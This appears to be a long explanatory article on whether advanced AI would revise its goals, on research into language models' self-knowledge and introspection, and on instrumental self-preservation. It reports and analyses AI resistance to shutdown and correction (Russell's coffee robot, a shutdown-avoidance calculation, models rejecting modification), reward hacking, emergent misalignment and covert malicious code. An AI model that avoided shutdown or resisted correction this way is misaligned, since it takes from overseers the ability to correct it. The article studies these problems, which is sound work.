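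3. *It reflects but never revises its goals.* He thinks this is almost always what would happen.
4. *It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.* He rules this out because in AI research a system's goal just is what it acts to achieve.

His answer to the third possibility is the standard argument for goal preservation. Suppose something prompts a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still judges by paperclips and compares two expected values:

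E[paperclips | keep the paperclip goal] and E[paperclips | switch to ecosystems]

If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips estimates that it will make a million by keeping that goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps the goal. More intelligence would make these estimates more accurate, but the machine would still be estimating how many paperclips each choice would produce.

The machine needs a self-model to make this comparison, because it has to understand that its goal will determine what it does later. A satnav doesn't understand this, so it does nothing to stop a passenger from changing the destination. A system that can represent its goal as its own can question that goal, but it can also resist attempts to change it.

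The same comparison can occasionally favour a change. Häggström imagines the paperclip maximizer being captured by a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor can read the maximizer's code, so it would know whether the goal had really changed. If the maximizer adopts the captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximizer works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

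This holds under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. Häggström notes that it seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

The business owner concluded that her business had not been worth wanting, but the captive gives up its goal while still judging everything by paperclips. A system can therefore change its final goal without reflective evaluation, so an engineer who noticed such a change couldn't infer that the system had gained any insight.

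Goals could also change because machines don't reason perfectly. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on a related paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) argues that no machine has a perfect model of the world, so it may alter its goal without foreseeing that it will. It may also settle for an action that is good enough when finding the best one would take too long. For example, a machine that accepts any plan expected to yield at least 900 paperclips might accept one that yields 950 and alters its goal, even though a longer search would have found one that yields 1,000 and leaves the goal alone. The argument for goal preservation is weaker for machines like this, but nothing about these changes makes the new goal better than the old one.

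### Whether a goal was ever final

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that if a machine switched goals for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worth more by that measure.

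This answer is consistent, but it makes goal preservation partly a matter of definition. If a system gives up a goal on reflection, we conclude that the goal wasn't final. So engineers who built a machine to make paperclips, and saw it make them for years, couldn't know from that alone that its paperclip goal was final. Häggström later concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

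People who doubt that humans revise their final goals argue similarly. In the forum discussion, one reader gave the example of someone who wants chocolate, reads about its fat content and decides against it. She valued being thin more, so the chocolate was only an instrumental goal. The reader thought that most of what people call goals are instrumental too, and that their final goals are hard for them to see. Häggström also suspects that people try out different goals because they don't know what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all. He compares the paperclip maximizer's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

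Müller conceded in the discussion that the paper contained no theory of goals. He wondered whether some goals must stay in place for anyone to judge anything, and said that answering this would take a theory of normative judgment, which he and Cannon didn't have. This is a large gap, because whether a machine could conclude that some things matter more than Go depends on the standard it would use to judge them. If Watson is right that people judge some of their ends by others, the business owner can judge her business by what it did to her friendships, but a machine that wants only paperclips has no other goal by which to judge that one.

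The philosophers' challenge is therefore strongest against machines with several standards that can conflict, and weak against pure maximizers, which appear to be possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible both in theory, like AIXI, and physically. Müller and Cannon had pointed out that AIXI can't revise its reward function. When a forum reader offered a version of AIXI as a counterexample to their argument, another participant likewise replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals. AIXI shows that a system could be extremely good at reaching its goals without questioning them, but not what a system that did question them would decide.

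### Understanding morality and being moved by it

Häggström responds to the charge that the line between the Go machine's thoughts is arbitrary by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is *weakly accessible* to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Everything on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider it. But intelligence includes not believing false things, so the thought that the moon is made of green cheese becomes less strongly accessible as a machine gets more intelligent.

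Häggström thinks that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false for the Go machine. For this machine, negative utility means winning fewer games. If everything else is equal, including the number of games it wins, killing everyone has zero utility.

This reading is strained, because a machine that understood English would know that people who call killing bad aren't talking about Go. Häggström's next suggestion avoids the problem. He supposes the sentence means that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could work out that both claims are true and still reply that it cares about winning at Go.

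In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung generalizes this reply. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and goals, so it allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning, and could even write the best papers in ethics, but have no motive to act on their conclusions.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. He draws partly on evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, machines that developed high general intelligence would acquire moral abilities by default. Dung replies that a machine could have moral abilities without being motivated to act on them. That seems a little hasty, because Railton writes about being appropriately *responsive* to moral considerations, which may include being motivated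 by them. If children learn what upsets other people partly by minding when they are upset, it could be hard to build a machine that knows what upsets people but doesn't mind when they are upset, even if such a machine is possible.

Dung thinks current AI systems give some support to the orthogonality thesis. Engineers can train a reinforcement learner to become excellent at maximizing more or less any reward, including a pointless one. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles endlessly instead of playing as intended. Dung assumes that the reward determines the system's goal, which isn't always true. The robot that was trained to fetch coffee learned to go right instead, though this unintended goal was no more moral than the intended one. He also leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of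 complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, developing those abilities would somewhat limit the system's goals.

### What moral realism would change

The Go machine could ignore the Ten Commandments because they were just one more set of facts. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks or wants. Häggström accepts that moral realism could defeat his argument, but only if two other claims are also true: any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truth, and any agent that knew it would be compelled to act on it. The second claim is a form of *moral internalism*. He calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three are true, the paperclip maximizer will give up paperclips, unless making them happens to be morally right.

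In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. He thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so probably fewer people accept both than one would expect from these figures. Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

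Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. He asks us to consider an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making a sincere moral judgment when she calls something wrong, because a sincere one would motivate her. They would say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. They could also refuse to call the machine superintelligent because it can't make sincere moral judgments, but it would still be just as capable of making paperclips.

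This claim is only about what counts as a moral judgment. Häggström's Tall Order requires the stronger claim that moral knowledge changes what any sufficiently intelligent mind wants, even one that had no interest in morality before. He is sceptical of this but doesn't rule it out, and he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk from AI without eliminating it.

Müller and Cannon think people who warn about this risk face a problem if they reject moral realism. They argue that if any goal is as good as any other, someone who calls human extinction bad is only expressing their own ethics, and we can't even discuss whether someone who welcomes extinction is wrong. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. People who share some values can argue about what follows from them. It's harder to see how they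 could argue with a machine that shares none of them, which is why the Go machine is a worrying example.

### Whether goals need reasons

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks the argument for goal preservation wrongly separates a system's goal from its understanding of the world. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that a general intelligence may well change its final goal as it learns. He calls this full autonomy, after Kant's idea that an autonomous being gives itself its law.

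Totschnig grants that human examples don't settle the question. A woman who has devoted her life to a political cause may decide to devote it to her family instead. Defenders of goal preservation reply that evolution and society left her with a jumble of competing motives, so the cause was never truly her final goal, and that engineers can give machines a more orderly set of motives. Totschnig thinks this reply is probably right in some cases, so he looks for an argument that doesn't depend on people.

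His first argument is that learning about the world can change what a goal means. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has used up all the paper and all the people. Is a bent piece of wire still a paperclip if nobody can use it as one? If the machine decides that it isn't, it will stop well before it has converted the whole universe. The philosopher Steve Petersen, who raised this question, thought that engineers might avoid it by specifying the exact alloy, shape and size of the objects. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories, which can turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. A machine with an outdated goal could be like a modern chemist whose instructions refer to phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things released. She would have to decide whether to follow what the writers meant or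 what they would have meant if they had known about oxygen.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give a machine a goal like "serve humanity", but less so if the machine's goal isn't a description. If the robot in the corridor gets a reward whenever a sensor detects a cup in its hand, revising its model of physics doesn't change what triggers the reward. Even a machine that reinterprets "paperclip" is still trying to make paperclips.

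In the second, more ambitious argument, Totschnig holds that a general intelligence would understand that a goal's authority comes from some value it serves. A goal that served no value would be irrelevant, so the machine would adopt only goals it considered valid in light of the values it recognized. He says philosophers have proposed four sources for such values: the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual's own will. Whichever is right, he expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values there.

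A defender of goal preservation can answer that justifications have to end somewhere. A woman who likes sugar doesn't need a higher value to like it, and learning that her liking has no justification wouldn't stop her from eating it. Korsgaard's lawyer could keep asking for reasons because she already treated her desires as needing them. The paperclip maximizer could know that people question their goals this way without ever questioning its own.

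The Ethics Blog (2022) makes a related criticism. It credits Totschnig with noticing that the paperclip story projects today's specialized systems onto a future general intelligence, but suspects that he is projecting too, since his AI reconsiders its final goals in a thoroughly human way. Calling an intelligence "general" implies neither that it would keep its final goals nor that it would reconsider them. Whether a machine asks for reasons probably depends on how it was built and trained, and Häggström thinks the same may be true of how often it reflects.

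### Reflection and conflict with people

Most of this dispute is about whether reflection would protect people from a machine with a bad goal, but a machine that can reject a bad goal can presumably reject a good one too. Totschnig describes his conclusion as both good and bad news: people needn't fear a machine that pursues paperclips to the end of the universe, but they can't hope to keep a superhuman machine under their control.

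The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen go further. As Blackman summarizes their view in *Existentialist Risk*, it is impossible to align the moral values of an artificial general intelligence with our own, because whoever creates such a machine also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values it was given. Giving the machine good values at the start does not remove this danger, which comes from its ability to choose values. But "impossible" seems too strong. A woman raised to be kind is free to reject kindness, but she may think about it carefully and stay kind. A machine with the same freedom may also keep its values, though this cannot be guaranteed.

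Reflection can therefore make conflict more or less likely, depending on the system's original goals and the standards it uses to judge them. Suppose a hospital builds a robot to do what its patients ask. If the robot can't question this goal, it will bring a diabetic patient as many doughnuts as she orders. If it can, it might decide that her health matters more than her wishes and lock the doughnuts away, and it might later resist the hospital's attempts to correct it. The unreflective robot would be the safer choice here. Now suppose a criminal builds a robot to talk pensioners out of their savings. If this robot reflects and refuses, it conflicts with its maker's intentions, but most people would be glad, because an unreflective robot would be more dangerous in the criminal's hands.

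Assuming that reflection on goals would not produce random results doesn't help much. A co-author of the paper made this assumption in the forum discussion, and a reader answered that non-random results could be worse if reflective machines all converged on the view that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them.

Taking a wider view doesn't determine what one will decide, either. In Müller and Cannon's example, an adult playing chess with a young child might realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Another reader pointed out that a parent might equally decide that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and play to crush her. Someone else imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more and more intelligent but never switch sides, because their loyalties come from history rather than logic.

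Some values are also hard to change through reflection because they discourage it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* observes that fanatical ideologies forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil, and so would plausibly survive even a long period of reflection. People can therefore preserve a goal even though they have many competing motives. A machine with many competing standards might likewise use its intelligence to defend whichever one had become dominant.

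Even reflection that reached the moral truth might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the objectively right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. If so, a superintelligence that acted on this truth would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Everyone would die, because human brains are not that arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the Milky Way is set aside for people and their descendants, and a hundred billion other galaxies are used for pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments for thinking that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that view.

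The timing of reflection also matters. One forum reader didn't believe that the Go machine would ever change its mind, but pointed out that even if it did, it could first destroy all life, fill the galaxies with computers and prove every possible theorem about Go. It might not notice that Go didn't matter until thirty million years later.

None of this makes an unreflective machine safe. The paperclip maximizer is frightening because it never seriously questions its goal. Müller and Cannon also think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. An unreflective machine would be reassuring only if its designers had given it the right goal and it kept to that goal as they understood it.

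Dennis considers a design between these extremes, in which a machine adopts and drops goals freely but must follow values that people have imposed on it. It might stop making paperclips once there were enough, because its higher standard was to serve humanity. She thinks such a machine might count as both fully autonomous and friendly, if people could specify their values accurately and the machine couldn't change them. If it discovered its values for itself, people could no longer be certain of shaping them.

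Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures a machine's final goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals as the machine reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere, so designers could in principle choose the goal the machine ends up with. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, the point can settle only on the goal that the true morality prescribes, and designers have no choice. The point might also never settle, or there might be a limited number of goals where it could. In that case, designers would have to work out which of those goals people could accept, then start the machine close enough to one of them that its reflection would lead it there.

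## What language models know about their own goals

Language models answer fluently when asked what they value. If their answers are accurate, the premise that AI systems lack self-awareness is false in one sense, because a system that describes its own goals correctly has some kind of self-model.

But a model might describe its goals fluently without knowing what they are. Language models learn to predict text, which includes a great deal of writing about AI assistants, along with novels and diaries in which people describe their inner lives. If so, a model that writes "I value honesty" is reproducing what such text makes likely, and it would write the same thing if it lied constantly. To rule this out, researchers need questions that a model couldn't answer from its training text alone.

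### Describing a habit that nobody mentioned

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether language models can describe their own learned habits. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models a little further) on examples that displayed a habit but never described it. In one setting, a model learned to choose gambles over smaller but certain rewards. Afterwards, the models could describe their habits. None of the examples included a statement that the model liked risk, so it couldn't have copied the description from them.

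Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran follow-up tests on models that anyone can download. They used three of Betley's settings: risky choices, computer code with security holes, and a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a particular word without using it. They asked the models whether they preferred risk or safety, to rate the security of their code from 0 to 100, or which of ten words they wanted the user to say. For models given the more extensive of two kinds of fine-tuning, they classed 100% of the answers about risk as self-aware, 82% of those about code, and 72% and 68% of those about two target words. They don't report how the models answered before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much it added.

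Their other results point to a rather shallow mechanism. Adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity had nearly the same effect as fine-tuning it. Perhaps the training makes the model favor risk in everything it does, including when it chooses between the words "risk" and "safety". Its self-description would then be correct and not copied from any text, but the model wouldn't have reached it by noticing its own choices. The lists for risk and for code also had almost nothing in common. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt a separate "self-aware persona" in each context instead of developing a unified self-awareness.

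Self-descriptions can also change when behaviour does. Some narrow kinds of fine-tuning make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models rated themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings moved back after further training realigned them. The effect was weaker in models misaligned by training on code, which sometimes answered with irrelevant programming instructions. A fixed script about AI assistants wouldn't produce these changes in ratings, but a general tendency to give harmful-sounding answers might.

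### Predicting one's own behaviour

These experiments gave models an unusual habit and then asked about it, whereas Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models about behaviour they already had. One of their nine evaluations measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, in each of many school and university subjects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between predictions and behaviour, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

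The correlation between the models' predictions of their own behaviour and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. The higher figure is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the controls did at least as well. The models' answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same questions correlated with their own behaviour at 0.28, and the average of what other models predicted about themselves correlated at 0.35. Models that read a record of their own past behaviour reached 0.19, while a different model that read the same record reached 0.28.

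For ordinary self-reports, the deflationary reading looks largely right. Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, and that asking a model about itself mostly retrieves this picture. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. One Llama model wrongly predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. The largest models did no better at describing themselves, although the data couldn't rule out a small improvement.

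An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), had more encouraging results. After fine-tuning, models predicted their own answers to hypothetical prompts better than other models trained on the same data did, so the difference must come from something about the model itself. The two results are compatible, though. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model computes its answer to a single prompt while processing that prompt, so training can teach it to report the answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

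A final goal, like a habit of interrupting people, shows in behaviour across many situations. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour isn't an easy way to teach it about its goals. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this, the models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models used to behave.

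### Detecting an injected concept

All these tests compare a model's reports with its behavior, but a test of introspection has to compare the reports with the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, devised such a test by changing a model's internal state and asking if it noticed.

He first recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it responded to "Tell me about bread". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. Then he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in only some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to name the concept and to report the injection before it wrote the word.

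At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models that Lindsey tested falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so the training text can't explain why the answers differed. Injections also didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. But when Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

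In another experiment, more closely related to goals, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model therefore seems to check what it was about to write, which is a primitive kind of access to its own intentions. But someone who can alter the activations can also make it claim an intention it never had.

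Several groups repeated the injection test on open models:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts and found that models often noticed an injection without knowing what it was. About 75% of one model's wrong guesses were "apple".
- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept early in a conversation and removed it before asking, so the model had to rely on stored traces. It rarely answered "yes" until they showed it a document explaining how AI introspection could work.
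- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing a model's learned tendency to refuse requests made it much better at detecting injections.

| Source | Model | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, also naming the concept | 0 of 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 trials |
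| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.2%, or 0.8% with the document |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8%, or 63.8% without refusal | 0%, or 7.3% without refusal |

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested a version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text. That version reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one, which is what the deflationary reading predicts. In another family of models, training to imitate good answers didn't produce the ability to tell the difference. That ability appeared only after developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

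These results are fragile, however. The document that helped one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' models made another less accurate. As a control, Lederman and Mahowald asked absurd questions during injections. At one setting, their Qwen model answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands. It answered "yes" even more often to the real question at that setting, so they think some of the effect is genuine.

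Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models might only be noticing that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody changed its activations. Two models that had passed the original test often classified these trials as injections too. The models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from a manipulated internal state when given a separate option for each. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

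A model that can't tell a strange prompt from a strange internal state may not be making a judgment about its own mind. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent the state as its own. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too high would reliably detect injections, but few people would say that it introspects. Singh and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that models introspect in this strong sense, but they don't conclude that models can't.

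### Reading what a model could report

Researchers can also look inside a model for the information it is in a position to report. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that estimates how a model's internal state affects the words it might produce later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

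Here h(ℓ, t) is the model's internal state at layer ℓ when it processes the word at position t, and h(final, t′) is its state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(ℓ, t) would alter h(final, t′), and E averages this over positions and a thousand texts. Multiplying an internal state by J(ℓ) and converting the result into word scores, as the model's last layer does, gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce.

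These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". In a model that developers had trained to exploit biases in its scoring system, the list included "reward" and "bias". In a model inclined to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed this part of a model's activity, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

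So a model can hold information about what it is doing in a form it could put into words, even when it doesn't. This is better evidence than a self-report because the words come from the model's internal state. But it is unclear whether "trick" represents the model *as* tricking someone or is just part of how it carries out the trick. Only the first would be the kind of self-model needed to judge one's own goal.

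### Experience

None of these results shows that a model has subjective experience. Lindsey does not address the question. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it, but they compare their findings to *access consciousness*, which means that information is available for reasoning and speech. Philosophers disagree about how access consciousness relates to subjective experience.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of injections to a two-stage circuit. Some of the network's features respond to a disturbance and suppress others that produce the default answer "no". This explanation would be equally true whether or not the model felt anything. Models' statements about their feelings are also weak evidence, because training shapes denials as well as claims. In the same paper's experiments, models detected injections more often after fine-tuning on answers that affirmed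 having thoughts. The premise that AI lacks phenomenal self-awareness may be true, but these experiments don't test it.

### Judging values as well as reporting them

A model can correctly describe itself as fond of risk without considering whether that is good. Much of the research on models' values studies what they prefer, which is first-order evaluation. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models avoided tedious tasks and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But the experiment doesn't show how the models judged their own choices.

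*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer to reflective evaluation because it let models repeatedly revise their own prompts. Three values appeared across all the models from the first revision onwards and remained very stable. Later revisions mostly added values suited to particular contexts, such as adaptability and care. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds of changes, but an independent judge couldn't tell those changes apart. Its consistency therefore seems to be weaker evidence of good reasons for its values than it would be in a person who had reconsidered her principles a hundred times.

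Judgments about being modified are easier to shift. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on statements about what they are, which changed their stated preferences about modification, replacement and copying. Some versions rejected changes to themselves more often. This is a little like Korsgaard's practical identities, where how someone describes herself affects what she will accept. But the models only answered questions about imaginary scenarios, and the researchers didn't test whether the answers carried over into behaviour.

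Other verdicts depend on how researchers ask for them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that having four models reason step by step before answering shifted their values towards self-enhancement (values such as power and achievement) and conservation (security and tradition). Since all four moved in the same direction, the shift looks more like a side effect of the method than a result of the models finding good reasons, so the answers they gave after reasoning may not be more considered.

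*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two matched much better when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions. When models could give a neutral answer in the scenarios, many kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the match fell to around zero or below.

Stated values are also a poor guide to behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation as a conflict between a model's stated values and asked how it would choose, its answers correlated at only 0.09 with what it did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) likewise reports a consistent gap between models' measured preferences and their behaviour, though it didn't include the latest frontier models. Researchers have also reported models sometimes acting to keep the values they acquired in training, but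 a paperclip maximizer would do the same without judging its goal.

Developers can train a model so that the principles it states guide its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal activity. When the researchers removed those concepts, most of the improvement disappeared, so what the model would have said on reflection was affecting what it did. But the researchers had chosen the principles, and the model had learned to state them without learning to ask whether they were right.

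## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

A system that never questions its goals may still have a reason to keep itself running. Many people find this implausible because they think of self-preservation as an instinct and see no reason for a machine to have one.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador (2019) made this case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and note that the goal has to come from elsewhere. Natural selection built the drives to survive and reproduce into even the simplest animal nervous systems. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they didn't need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador think people miss this because our ancestors used intelligence to gain social dominance.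 Orangutans are also very intelligent, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

LeCun and Zador may well be right that machines lack a survival drive. But the AI researcher Alexander Turner pointed out on his website, TurnTrout, that even if evolution gives creatures a survival instinct, that doesn't mean nothing else can make a system avoid shutdown.

### The argument over the coffee robot

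*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments in which several well-known researchers argued about the article after LeCun shared it online in September 2019. Russell replied that a robot needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown, and supported this with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However unlikely the human is to switch it off, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button.

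LeCun answered that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, so its owner could switch it off then. He thereby conceded that the robot would have that interest until the delivery. But he thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If something unforeseen went wrong, they could add new terms to the objective, much as laws do for people. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would build such a car.

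Zador doubted that switching off the human was the best plan. He argued that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the model he had defined, and that he also wanted to avoid robots that nobody could switch off. On safeguards, he cited LeCun's own remark that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, so a large company had already given a powerful system the wrong objective.

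The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the question was whether people could close the gap between the objectives they give machines and what they really want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk.

### When avoiding shutdown pays

A short calculation shows what Russell's argument depends on. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the robot and no coffee is worth 0, and the owner has a 0.2 probability of switching the robot off before it gets back. The robot can prevent this, perhaps by taking a longer route that avoids her, but doing so reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05.

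Accepting the risk: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Avoiding shutdown: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The robot takes the longer route, even though it earns no points for staying on. If coffee is worth 1 point, avoiding shutdown raises the robot's expected score whenever the penalty for doing so, in points, is smaller than the probability of shutdown. In Russell's model, pressing the button carries no penalty, so any risk of shutdown makes pressing it worthwhile. Zador was in effect saying that attacking people carries a large penalty in the real world. This is a good reason to expect the robot not to attack its owner, but it might still take the longer route.

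Several changes remove the incentive:

| Change | Accepting the risk | Avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Avoiding shutdown costs 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Shutdown earns the same reward as coffee | 1 | 0.95 |
| A second robot would finish the job nine times out of ten | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Designers subtract 0.2 for avoiding shutdown | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| The robot's model has no place for its own shutdown | 1 (by its own estimate) | 0.95 |

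The second robot makes a difference because the first avoided shutdown only for the sake of the coffee. The designers' penalty of 0.2 is the kind of safeguard LeCun had in mind. It works here, but a penalty of 0.1 would have been too small. If the coffee were worth 10 instead of 1, even 0.2 would be too small, because accepting the risk of shutdown would yield 8 and avoiding shutdown would yield 9.75.

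LeCun was also right that the incentive ends when the coffee arrives, at least if the robot is sure it has arrived. But a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee for ten years has a reason to avoid shutdown for most of that time.

In the last row, the robot ignores the switch because it wrongly expects that doing so will guarantee the coffee. Its real chance is still 0.8. A robot that plans ahead therefore has the incentive only if it represents the fact that pressing a certain switch would mean no coffee. It doesn't have to know that the switch is its own. A robot that knows unit 7 is bringing the coffee, but doesn't realize that it is unit 7, would have the same reason to keep people away from unit 7's switch.

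A robot that learns by trial and error needs even less of a self-model. If its owner switches it off on a fifth of its trips down the short corridor, its estimate of that corridor's value will settle near 0.8, while its estimate for the longer route will rise to 0.95. It will learn to take the longer route without representing shutdown. AIXI, which has no self-model, can also take its own death into account. So Russell's argument requires at most a minimal self-model, and doesn't require introspection or subjective experience.

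### What most goals have in common

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves. Chin summarizes the argument in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Drawing on economic theory, Omohundro expected any efficient goal-directed system to improve its own efficiency, protect its goals from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program these drives, because they follow from pursuing almost any goal rationally. Omohundro did allow for exceptions, predicting that AIs will have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*).

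Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions are best for most possible reward functions, rather than for one particular goal.

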